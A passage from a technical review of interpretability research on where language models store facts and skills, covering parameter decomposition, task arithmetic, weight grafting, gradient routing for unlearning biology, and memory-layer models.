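A search without an adversary found only six subcomponents, in the same two pathways. Running the model with just these six raised the probability of "her" to 89.5%, well above its probability in the original model. But when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to restore and how strongly, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six can produce the answer alone, but the intact model also has pathways that favour other words, and it needs further subcomponents to suppress them.

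Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since an adversary could lower the probability to 44.3%. More generally, a learned mask can select a small set of parts that passes a sufficiency test, and even outperforms the full model, while leaving out most of what the model normally uses.

### Editing one part by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, a researcher should be able to change that job by rewriting its output vector. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons such as ":)". They found six subcomponents in the output matrix of the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon but respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They edited one of them so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The new matrix is

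$$W' = W - \left(u_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right)v_c^\top$$

where $u_o$ is the unembedding vector for "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign before $u_c$ deletes the old output. The new output also has a minus sign because this subcomponent's input, $v_c \cdot x$, is negative on emoticons, so the two signs cancel and the score of "o" rises.

ROME also makes a rank-one change to an MLP output matrix, but its input direction comes from the key for a chosen subject. Here the input direction was already available from the decomposition, and the researchers needed no training examples to make the edit.

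The researchers compared the side effects with those of LoRA changes to the same matrix. LoRA with 10 training examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but it disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. They acknowledge that they picked emoticons because a few of the model's subcomponents handled emoticons and little else, so the result doesn't show that most behaviours are this easy to edit.

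### Tying weights to activations

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried a different method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, on larger models. It trains an encoder that represents the residual stream as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature switches on one rank-one component of a weight matrix. The active components have to reproduce that matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through the later layers.

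They decomposed one matrix in each of three models. To test whether a component had a clear meaning, they showed a language model five pieces of text, four that activated the component and one that activated a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported | 68% | 62% | 57% |
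| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Adversarial | 37% | 20% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues also deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature of the matrix's output, and compared the change in that feature with the change in other features. In Qwen, these edits were 6.7 times as selective as deleting random components. Edits based on the adversarial method were 0.9 times as selective as random deletion.

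These results favour the new method, but the adversarial one needs extensive tuning, so its near-chance scores may be partly due to its settings. Cao and colleagues also left out the training terms that make the components add up to the original matrix and make unneeded components safe to delete in any combination. Their components may be easier to interpret, but they are less certain to be the parts the model itself uses.

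The example closest to stored knowledge comes from decomposing all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small together. In one MLP layer, a component of the input matrix responds to names such as NBC, ABC and Fox. It interacts most strongly with a component of the output matrix that is active in news-related text in general. The interaction score is the first component's output, averaged over the cases where the second is active, multiplied by the dot product between the first's output direction and the second's input direction. A high score makes the link plausible, but it doesn't show that deleting the pair would remove the fact that NBC broadcasts news from the model.

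### Models with few weights to begin with

Another option is to train a model whose individual weights are easier to interpret. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short description could predict when each remaining MLP weight matters.

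Researchers set a single weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs that might identify such tokens. One weight, for example, mattered near words about speech, such as "called" and "shouted". They scored each program by restoring the weight only at the tokens the program identified, then only at the other tokens.

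Suppose that deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only at the tokens the program selects reduces the increase to 0.002, those tokens account for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only at all the other tokens reduces the increase to 0.009, they account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it is 80%. To pass, a program had to score at least 75% and select no more than half of all tokens.

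| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code (about 99% zeros) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories (about 98% zeros) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable description. The test also shows only when a weight matters, so a weight that matters near "France" might store a fact about the country or just help the model recognize its name.

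### Has any of this isolated a stored fact?

None of these experiments isolated a stored fact. The closest results were the female signal for "princess" and the link between NBC and news, both properties that many words share.

The adversarial decomposition would probably have missed many facts even if the model stored each one separately. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a subcomponent as in use only if its average importance was above one in a million. A subcomponent for a single fact that comes up once in ten million tokens would fall below that threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that facts are stored in the embeddings, but the decomposition could not have found any such facts because it left the embedding and unembedding matrices whole.

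Spare copies of a fact can also make this method's results misleading, as they do when researchers score neurons one at a time. If one copy produces the same output as both, the method can mark only one as needed, and deleting it would not stop recall because the other remains.

A fairer test would use a model trained on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, because researchers would know every fact in them and how often it appeared. They could delete the parts that the decomposition marks as needed for one person's birth city, then check whether the model still recalls that person's other details and other people's birth cities.

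Decomposing larger models takes a lot of compute. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it was used on. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens, and each step also involved several updates to the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger importance network and possibly more adversarial updates. The activation-supported method does not use an adversary, but Cao and colleagues applied it to only one attention matrix in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

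## Moving trained weight changes between models

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Researchers can subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it. The difference contains everything that the new data changed and is simpler to study than a whole model. It has one number for each weight, so researchers can add it to any model with the same architecture, subtract it, or copy only part of it.

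### Adding and subtracting tasks

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this difference a task vector. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}^t$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$, then

$$\tau_t = \theta_{\text{ft}}^t - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

Here $\tau$ can be one task vector, its negative or a sum of several, and the researchers choose the strength $\lambda$ on held-out data.

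"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested subtraction by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on offensive online comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the weight change from this fine-tuning, called a task vector, from the original model cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure.

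Subtracting trained weight changes also worked on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. For the largest version, it lowered average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but lowered target accuracy only to 60.9%. The control task therefore seems to have lost no more than it would from any change of similar size. This is a good single dissociation, but as with suppressing an ability by a low-rank change, it doesn't show that the original model stored the ability in the weights that changed most.

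Adding two of the image task vectors gave a single model that kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. The best combination of all eight kept 91.2%. Later measurements show more interference. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that summed task vectors kept between 77% and 91% of single-task accuracy across six CLIP and T5 models.

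Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors are typically close to right angles, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a condition for adding them safely. It isn't sufficient, however. Take two changes to the same matrix:

$$\Delta_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

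Two weight changes can be at right angles as lists of numbers and still interfere. For example, if $\Delta_1$ copies the first entry of the input to the first entry of the output, and $\Delta_2$ copies it to the second, they are at right angles because no weight changes in both. But if task 1 uses the input $(1,0)$, $\Delta_1$ alone adds $(1,0)$ to the output, while the two together add $(1,1)$. Adding $\Delta_2$ leaves this matrix's output on task 1 unchanged only if $\Delta_2$ gives zero on the inputs that task 1 uses. Two random vectors with millions of entries are also nearly at right angles, so the angle is weak evidence that two tasks depend on different parameters.

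The model's nonlinear parts seem to add to the interference. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) compared ordinary CLIP models with linear approximations, in which the effects of separate weight changes add up. The linear versions had lower accuracy after addition, so ordinary models benefit from nonlinear effects. But the linear versions kept a larger share of their single-task accuracy, and subtraction worked better on them.

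### Grafting a few thousand weights

A task vector usually changes every weight a little. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest part of it that still carries the skill. They grafted weights with a mask $\gamma$ that is 1 for each weight to copy and 0 for the rest:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

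The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. They started from the weights that had changed most, then adjusted the mask by gradient descent to lower the task loss.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with about 100 million parameters, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. In the main experiments, copying fewer than 8,500 of the fine-tuned weights, or 0.01% of the model, into the original model recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. GPT-2 needed 0.05% of its weights. The accuracy percentages overstate the recovery because they include what a model would get by guessing. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, where guessing gives 50%, the model with the copied weights scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%. The copied weights therefore recovered 96% of the fine-tuned accuracy but 91% of its margin over guessing.

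The grafted weights depend on the rest of the pretrained model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, even keeping 90% of the weights did not preserve the skill. The few thousand grafted weights probably adapt abilities that RoBERTa already had to produce the answers the task requires. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that something similar can happen with facts in a simplified model. Fine-tuning can make stored facts available in a new question format without showing each fact again, provided that the examples cover enough of the ways the pretraining data expressed the relations. The weight difference would then help the model retrieve those facts without containing them.

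How concentrated a skill looks also depends on the optimizer. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. When models were fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a common optimizer that scales each weight's step separately, small grafts worked well only when training also penalized the total size of the weight changes.

Panigrahi and colleagues then fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together and trained a mask for each. The masks overlapped very little, though somewhat more for similar tasks. This is weak evidence that the tasks use separate weights, because random masks this small would hardly overlap either, and Bayazit and colleagues found little overlap even between weight masks for identical facts. The effects of the grafts are better evidence. Grafting each task's weights helped that task and a few related ones, and combining the masks for a group of tasks kept about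 70% of the group's accuracy gains, with little benefit to unrelated tasks.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Even when a graft succeeds, the fine-tuned model may not need the copied weights. To test that, researchers can put the original weights back into it. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, swapped all the weights in layers 13 to 18 in both directions between a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B and its general-purpose parent. Copying the medical model's layers into the parent raised the parent's score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. Copying the parent's layers into the medical model left its score about the same, at 73.0% before and 73.8% after. The fine-tuned weights in those layers could therefore supply medical ability, but the medical model didn't depend on them.

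The same team grafted groups of neighbouring layers from six reasoning-trained models into matching instruction-tuned ones. They chose the layers whose activations during mathematics had changed most in how they related to the rest of the model. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points, while grafts of the same width that avoided these layers lowered it. In five of the six pairs, the reasoning-trained model was also better at factual questions, by 7.6 to 21.8 points, but the grafted models gained little or none of that advantage. Grafting can therefore transfer mathematical skill without factual recall. The study did not look for layers that would transfer recall without mathematical skill.

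### Following a new fact through the prompt

These grafts give every token the same mixture of weights, so they can't show whether a model attaches a new fact to a name as it reads it or fetches the fact just before answering. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, change the weights while the model reads the prompt. For "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", the procedure is:

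1. Decide which weight matrices, in which layers, will have their fine-tuned values at each token. One choice is every matrix at "Brad" and "Pitt" and none elsewhere.
2. Process the first token with its selection, and save the attention keys and values from each layer.
3. Restore the original weights, load the selection for the next token and process it. Attention reads the saved keys and values from earlier tokens, whichever weights produced them.
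4. Continue to the last token and read off the prediction.

Moving a weight change leaves the earlier computation in place and changes only the next operation, whereas patching overwrites an activation along with everything earlier layers put into it.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned each of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 1.1 2B on 1,000 invented film records, which they turned into about 10,000 short articles and questions. One dataset paired real actors in made-up films, another used made-up actors as well, and a third shuffled the casts of real films. The models then had to name an actor's co-star. An answer counted as correct if the token for the right name was among the model's five most probable.

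All four models performed almost as well as after full fine-tuning when only the first actor's name and the last token were processed with fine-tuned weights, but scored near zero when everything except those two places was. In some models and prompts, fine-tuned weights at one of the two places were enough. Using them at the last token alone worked much better in Gemma and Llama than in the other two models, while GPT-2 XL seemed to depend most on having them at the name. GPT-2 XL did far better than the other three models when every token except the last had fine-tuned weights; the others scored near zero.

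A model can therefore attach a new fact to a name early and also retrieve it late, and the balance differs between models. This shows when the changed weights act, but not where they are. Every token passes through the same matrices, so a change to one MLP layer could act at both "Pitt" and "with".

Models trained on "A starred with B" usually fail when asked about B. The team used this failure to find the matrices behind late fetching. They trained one model on a single order of the names and another on both orders, then tested the order that only the second was trained on. At the last token, they copied the second model's attention output matrices and MLP layers into the first. In Gemma and Llama, this worked nearly as well as copying all of attention and the MLP, and most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. The query, key and value matrices needed training on this kind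 of sentence but not on the tested order. However, the first model's training data also paired the two names, so its vector for one actor may already have contained information about the other. A model trained on different actors would be a cleaner control.

The result partly carries over to ordinary text. After Gemma was trained on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewordings of each, the weight changes from the two places together again nearly matched full fine-tuning, but those from either place alone were weaker. Gentler fine-tuning on the invented films also made the changes from each place weaker alone. Changes from one place may therefore be enough mainly when the model has been trained intensively on the facts.

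### One fact at two depths

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* that the layer where a model stores a new fact affects what the model can infer from it. They taught OLMo-7B new facts that it had to combine with what it already knew. In the first-hop test, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, then had to say which language people in his city speak. In the second-hop test, it learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then had to name the mayor of the city with the Senso-ji temple.

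During fine-tuning, they froze either the first 24 layers or the last 8, so only the other layers changed. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the options, where 0 is the top rank.

| Frozen layers | First-hop fact | Second-hop fact | First-hop inference | Second-hop inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
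| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.20 | 9.10 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The inferences form a double dissociation because of the order of the layers. To name the language, the model must retrieve "Tokyo" early enough for later layers to look up "Japanese". To name the mayor, it must first work out that the temple is in Tokyo, so the new fact has to be in a layer after that step. The model recalls the new facts perfectly in both cases, so a test of direct recall would miss both failures.

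Freezing shows that either group of layers can hold a new fact, but it also forces the model to use the unfrozen layers. To study unrestricted fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues estimated how much each component's fine-tuned weights would help if only those weights were copied into the original model. Early and middle MLP layers at the person's name mattered most for the first test, and late MLP layers at the last token mattered most for the second. Some late attention heads also stored part of the facts. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning stores facts redundantly across layers, and they recommend editing a fact at every depth.

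They also showed that adding a weight change from one model to another can transfer the ability to infer new facts from known ones. They assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained a model first on the "dax" facts and then on the implications, and kept only the weight change from the second stage. Adding this change to a model that had learned different "dax" facts improved the average rank of the new implications from 9.13 to 1.13. A weight change from training on the implications without the facts improved it only to 8.38. The transfer also included some of the original implications, so the first model had memorized some of them instead of inferring them all from the facts.

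### Where different kinds of learning take hold

Fine-tuning can teach more than facts. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared five kinds of learning in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained LoRA changes in an early, middle or late group of layers, or in all layers. The table shows one of the best groups for each kind of learning. "Learned" is accuracy on new examples and rewordings of the trained material, and "transferred" is accuracy on cases that go beyond it.

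| What the model learned | Layers | Learned | Transferred | Learned, all layers | Transferred, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new word for a known concept | Early | 97.2% | 40.6% | 99.7% | 84.9% |
| A new fact | Late | 52.1% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 82.0% |
| When to respond in a certain way | Late | 93.1% | 87.5% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| An invented causal rule | Middle | 98.5% | 68.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |
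| A procedure with ordered steps | Middle | 75.6% | 62.4% | 82.7% | 68.7% |

The difference between regions was among the largest for facts. Early layers learned only 32.4% of the material and transferred 20.4%. Late layers also transferred facts better than early ones in all five model families tested. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that facts confined to late layers may be useless as the first step of an inference, a drawback that these scores might not reflect.

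Restricting which layers could change sometimes made learning more precise. When only early layers could change, models correctly withheld a new word in 68.0% of cases where it didn't apply, compared with 39.7% when all layers could change. For rules about how to respond, changing late layers worked best for teaching the response, while changing middle layers worked best for teaching when not to give it.

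The main patterns largely persisted when Ramnauth and Scassellati matched the number of trained parameters. But the choice of model explained more of the variation across models (34.2%) than the kind of learning did (25.0%). The results show where a weight change can teach a model something, which isn't necessarily where unrestricted training would make the change. The researchers say the results don't imply separate modules.

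### Fine-tuned facts and pretrained facts

Fine-tuning can store a fact in a different place than pretraining would have, because each gradient step depends on the model's current state. For a single token, each step adds a rank-one component to a weight matrix, built from the matrix's input and the loss gradient at its output. These steps change every layer that can help produce the new answer. The layers with the largest gradients and activations change most, whether or not they store the old answer.

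A later layer may therefore learn to outweigh an earlier one that still holds the old answer, much as an edit to a single fact can. Nief and colleagues obtained similar results for invented films and for real films with shuffled casts, so overwriting old associations looked much like adding new ones. This is consistent with a later layer outweighing an earlier one, but they didn't test whether the model still stored the old casts.

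Pretraining also mixes facts with their consequences, which favors storing the facts in a form the model can use for inference, while a fine-tuning set may contain only the facts. When Feng and colleagues trained a model on the invented implications before the facts behind them, it learned both but was much worse at drawing the same kind of inference from new facts, even though it could recall them.

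The layers that Feng and colleagues identified broadly match those that earlier studies found in pretrained models. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) also reports several equivalent paths through the layers for the same pretrained fact, but does not establish whether a model uses the deeper paths in an ordinary run. However, two facts can lie in the same range of layers and still depend on different weights, so a graft that carries a fine-tuned fact does not show where a pretrained fact is stored.

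## Training a model so that knowledge sits in a chosen place

Fine-tuning experiments show where a model can store new knowledge, but researchers still have to guess where it stored what it learned in pretraining. They can avoid guessing by choosing which weights each training example may change. Gradient descent stores knowledge by changing weights, so this choice also determines where the model stores what it learns from each example. Researchers can then delete those weights to test a location they chose in advance.

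Feng and colleagues restricted where a model could store new knowledge by freezing some layers during fine-tuning. This control was coarse because everything in the new data went into the same unfrozen layers. Newer methods treat each training example differently within a single run.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. Training computes gradients backwards, from the loss to the first layer. If $v$ is a value inside the network and each $u$ is a value computed directly from it, the routed gradient for one example is

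$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an $\alpha$ to 0 blocks the gradient along its path. The mask does not affect the forward pass, so the model still uses all its weights to make the prediction.

The team used this method to put virology knowledge into 80 chosen neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They picked 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and let only the chosen neurons in those layers learn from these tokens. After training, they deleted the chosen neurons.

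The deletion alone was not selective, raising the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and another 20 on two of the biology texts. This left the loss 0.18 above its original value on biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The general damage was easy to repair, perhaps because the rest of the model had adapted to receiving some output from the missing neurons. The biology loss was still 0.17 higher when the researchers excluded the 20 chosen tokens from the score, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

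### Why unlabelled examples go to the same weights

The effect spread to the rest of virology, even though the twenty tokens cover very little of it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in the chosen neurons. When the model later trains on unlabelled text about the same subject, those neurons are active and help predict it, which leaves less error for other neurons to learn from.

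The formula for an MLP layer shows part of the reason. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The gradients for neuron $i$'s output and input weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = a_i(x)\, g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_i} = (v_i \cdot g)\, f'(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\, x$$

A neuron that responds strongly to virology has a large $a_i(x)$, so its output weights change most when the model trains on another virology text. As the predictions improve, $g$ shrinks for every neuron.

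In another test, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the tokens whose output vectors aligned most closely with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which the team had routed.

A comparison with an older method, DEMix, supports the explanation. DEMix sends labelled text through one MLP and all other text through another. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests from a small model trained on children's stories. When some of these stories had no label, deleting the DEMix module for forests did not remove the subject, because the unlabelled stories had passed only through the other module. Gradient routing removed it, and worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training, but the model performed worse on the remaining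 stories. Absorption seems to require that the chosen neurons take part in predicting unlabelled text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, reserving one attention head and 64 neurons per layer for Spanish. They then switched off all masks and measured the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text mostly changed the Spanish weights, and English text mostly changed the others.

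The other weights learned very little Spanish, even though they received gradients of similar size from both languages. In a run with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the model without its Spanish weights knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

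### Removing biology from a language model

Cloud and colleagues mask the gradient at a neuron's activation, which lies between its input and output weights. This blocks the gradient for the input weights $k_i$ but not for the output weights $v_i$, so a biology text can still change $v_i$ in neurons meant for other subjects. The masking also distorts the gradients that earlier layers receive. Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, instead computes all the gradients normally and then discards the ones for weights that an example may not change.

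| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the biology weights |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the biology weights | All except the biology weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The training in the second row teaches the model to work without its biology weights, which should reduce the general damage that Cloud and colleagues saw after deletion.

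One experiment used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons were set aside for biology. For comparison, one model was trained without the biology articles, and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A figure of 99% for biology means the model was no better at biology than an ordinary model after 1% of its training.

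| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking, then deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Training without biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Training without biology or related articles | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Performance on other subjects dropped only slightly, equivalent to using 5% less training compute (6% in the paper's summary). Both filtered models did better than an ordinary model there because they were trained on fewer subjects with the same compute. The drop on related subjects is harder to judge. It was much larger than the drop from leaving out biology articles, possibly because some medical text had also come to use the biology weights.

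These figures describe the model only after the deletion, so they do not show how much knowledge the deletion removed. Before the deletion, the model's figure for biology was already 85%, which put it at the level of an ordinary model after 15% of training. It had never learned the subject well, presumably because so few weights were allowed to learn it. The deletion lowered it to the level of an ordinary model after 1% of training.

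A looser version is better evidence of localization. It had 256 biology neurons per layer, and biology text could also change the embeddings and MLP output matrices. The figure for biology was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards, so this model held a fair amount of biology knowledge and deletion removed most of it. Deletion removed more in the tighter version, but that model held less biology knowledge to begin with.

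Shilov and colleagues also tested how quickly the knowledge came back. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject, needed 50 steps. The model with its biology weights deleted needed 350, the same as the model trained on the most heavily filtered data. A model trained on data with only the biology articles removed needed 325.

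The fast recovery after RMU suggests that much of the knowledge had stayed in the weights. After gradient masking, the model relearned biology about as slowly as one that had never seen the biology articles. A generally weaker model might also learn slowly, so the researchers repeated the comparison with models trained without those articles and stopped early, at a similar loss on general subjects. The gradient-masked model still roughly matched them, but its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the removal may have been superficial.

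### Replacing a whole memory

Deleting a chosen store shows that a model needs it, and replacing the store with another can show that the facts come from it. Dugan and colleagues tried this swap, and also constructed fact-storing MLPs to show how few parameters such a store needs.

One study trained an MLP to store pairs of books and authors, froze it, and trained a one-layer transformer around it on sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". The study then replaced the MLP with one that paired the same books with different authors. Without further training, the transformer named the new authors with over 99% accuracy. Its loss on the other words in the sentences, such as "author" and "of", rose by only about 3%.

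This test reverses the one by Ravfogel and colleagues, who kept the MLP and replaced the subjects' embeddings. Each test worked in models suited to it, so a transformer can store facts in either the MLP or the subjects' embeddings.

The result depends heavily on the design. Dugan and colleagues removed the residual connections and fixed attention's value and output matrices so that attention could only pass vectors along. They also added a separate trainable layer for language and a router that chose between it and the stored facts. Attention therefore had little ability to memorize authors, and the model could process ordinary words largely without the MLP that the researchers replaced.

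They also compared swapping with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on a model that held 16,000 facts. When they changed about 10% of the facts, swapping scored twice as high as the other methods on a combined measure of new facts, old facts and paraphrases. But a replacement MLP has to be trained on every fact it should keep, and nobody has a full list of the facts in a pretrained language model. ROME and MEMIT need only a sample of the model's activations.

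### Stored facts that the model cannot reach

Yanan Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, studied a transformer with a separate memory for facts. A block of three layers runs four times, and after each of the first three runs the model reads the memory and adds the result to its residual stream. The memory is a mixture of 128 experts, and a router picks two for each token.

The models learned roughly 40,000 invented facts that link 2,000 entities. They also had to combine facts, for example to name the mayor of the city where someone lives. To do this, a model reads the memory once to find the city, then uses the city in a second reading to find the mayor. The two-step questions in the test used new combinations of facts.

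Niu then set parts of five trained models to zero. The table gives average accuracy.

| Deleted part | Single facts | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| A random 25% of the experts' parameters | 99.7% | 52.4% |
| A random 50% of them | 79.1% | 2.0% |
| A random 75% of them | 11.6% | 0.1% |
| All of them | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| The router | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| The MLP layers outside the memory | 20.6% | 0.1% |

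Deleting the router did as much harm as deleting all the experts, although the router has only 98,304 parameters, about 0.15% of the memory. The experts' weights were unchanged, so they still held every association, but the model could not select the expert that held the fact it needed. Putting the router's weights back would restore recall without teaching the model anything about the facts.

The router is probably too small to store the facts, though an experimenter who deleted parts one at a time and measured recall might easily have concluded that it did. Choosing one of 2,000 entities takes about 11 bits, so 40,000 random facts need roughly 440,000 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the router could hold fewer than 200,000 bits.

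The partial deletions separate recalling a fact from combining it with another. If they had made two-step questions fail only by removing one of the two facts, accuracy would have been about 80% (0.807 × 0.997²) after the 25% deletion and about 50% after the 50% deletion. It was actually 52% and 2%, so most of the failures the deletions caused must have another explanation.

One likely cause is that combining facts requires a more exact output from the memory. To answer a single question, the model only has to score the right city above the others. In a two-step question, the vector for that city also has to work as a key for the next reading. A damaged expert may return a vector that is close enough to identify the city but not to work as a key. Garcia and colleagues similarly found that slightly inexact keys stopped a transformer from using facts that its MLP held. Niu could test this by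 inserting an undamaged vector for the city before the second reading.

These results do not show a double dissociation, because no deletion impaired recall of single facts while sparing two-step questions. No deletion could be expected to, since answering a two-step question requires both facts. Niu therefore describes the result as a difference in how much damage each ability tolerates.

In the study, switching off the memory's entire output left 33% of single facts intact, but setting all the experts to zero left only 2%. Niu points out that the router stays in place in the second case, but this does not obviously explain why zeroing the experts did more harm.

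### When an edit carries over to a second step

Niu found that each fact depended mainly on one expert, and that the model used the same expert whether a question asked for the fact directly or needed it as a second step. As a result, editing a single row of that expert's weights changed the direct answer every time, and 98.9% of the two-step answers changed to match.

The same experiment on other designs shows that this result depends heavily on architecture. The models were compared on a shared set of facts, counting only edits that changed the direct answer. The two-step answer changed to match in 71% to 96% of cases in models with a memory, 4% to 30% in looped models without one, and 0% to 3% in an ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer also failed at new combinations of facts, so it had probably memorized the two-step answers as separate copies, which the edit would not have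 changed.

Whether two tasks share a stored fact may therefore depend on whether the design makes the model read the same place twice. But the comparison is uneven, because Niu located the facts much more carefully in the looped model with a memory than in the one without. A better choice of weights in the model without a memory might have made edits carry over more often.

### From purpose-built models to ordinary ones

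The router result is a counterexample that matters for models of any size. Ordinary transformers have no separate router, but damage to the attention and early MLP layers that produce their keys could block access to stored knowledge in the same way.

Models designed to store knowledge in a chosen place provide much less evidence about where ordinary models keep theirs. Dugan and colleagues' design left almost nowhere else to store the facts, and how Niu's models store facts depends on the storage available in the design. A looped model without a memory recalled 99.8% of single facts, so in a model with a memory, the other layers could have stored them too. Those layers stored far fewer facts when training gave the model another place to put them.

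Absorption is more suggestive, since it works on unlabelled text with ordinary gradients. In a standard model, neurons that happen to respond to a subject early in training might likewise come to store more knowledge about it later. But in these experiments, labelled examples gave one group of neurons that early advantage, and ordinary pretraining has no such labels.

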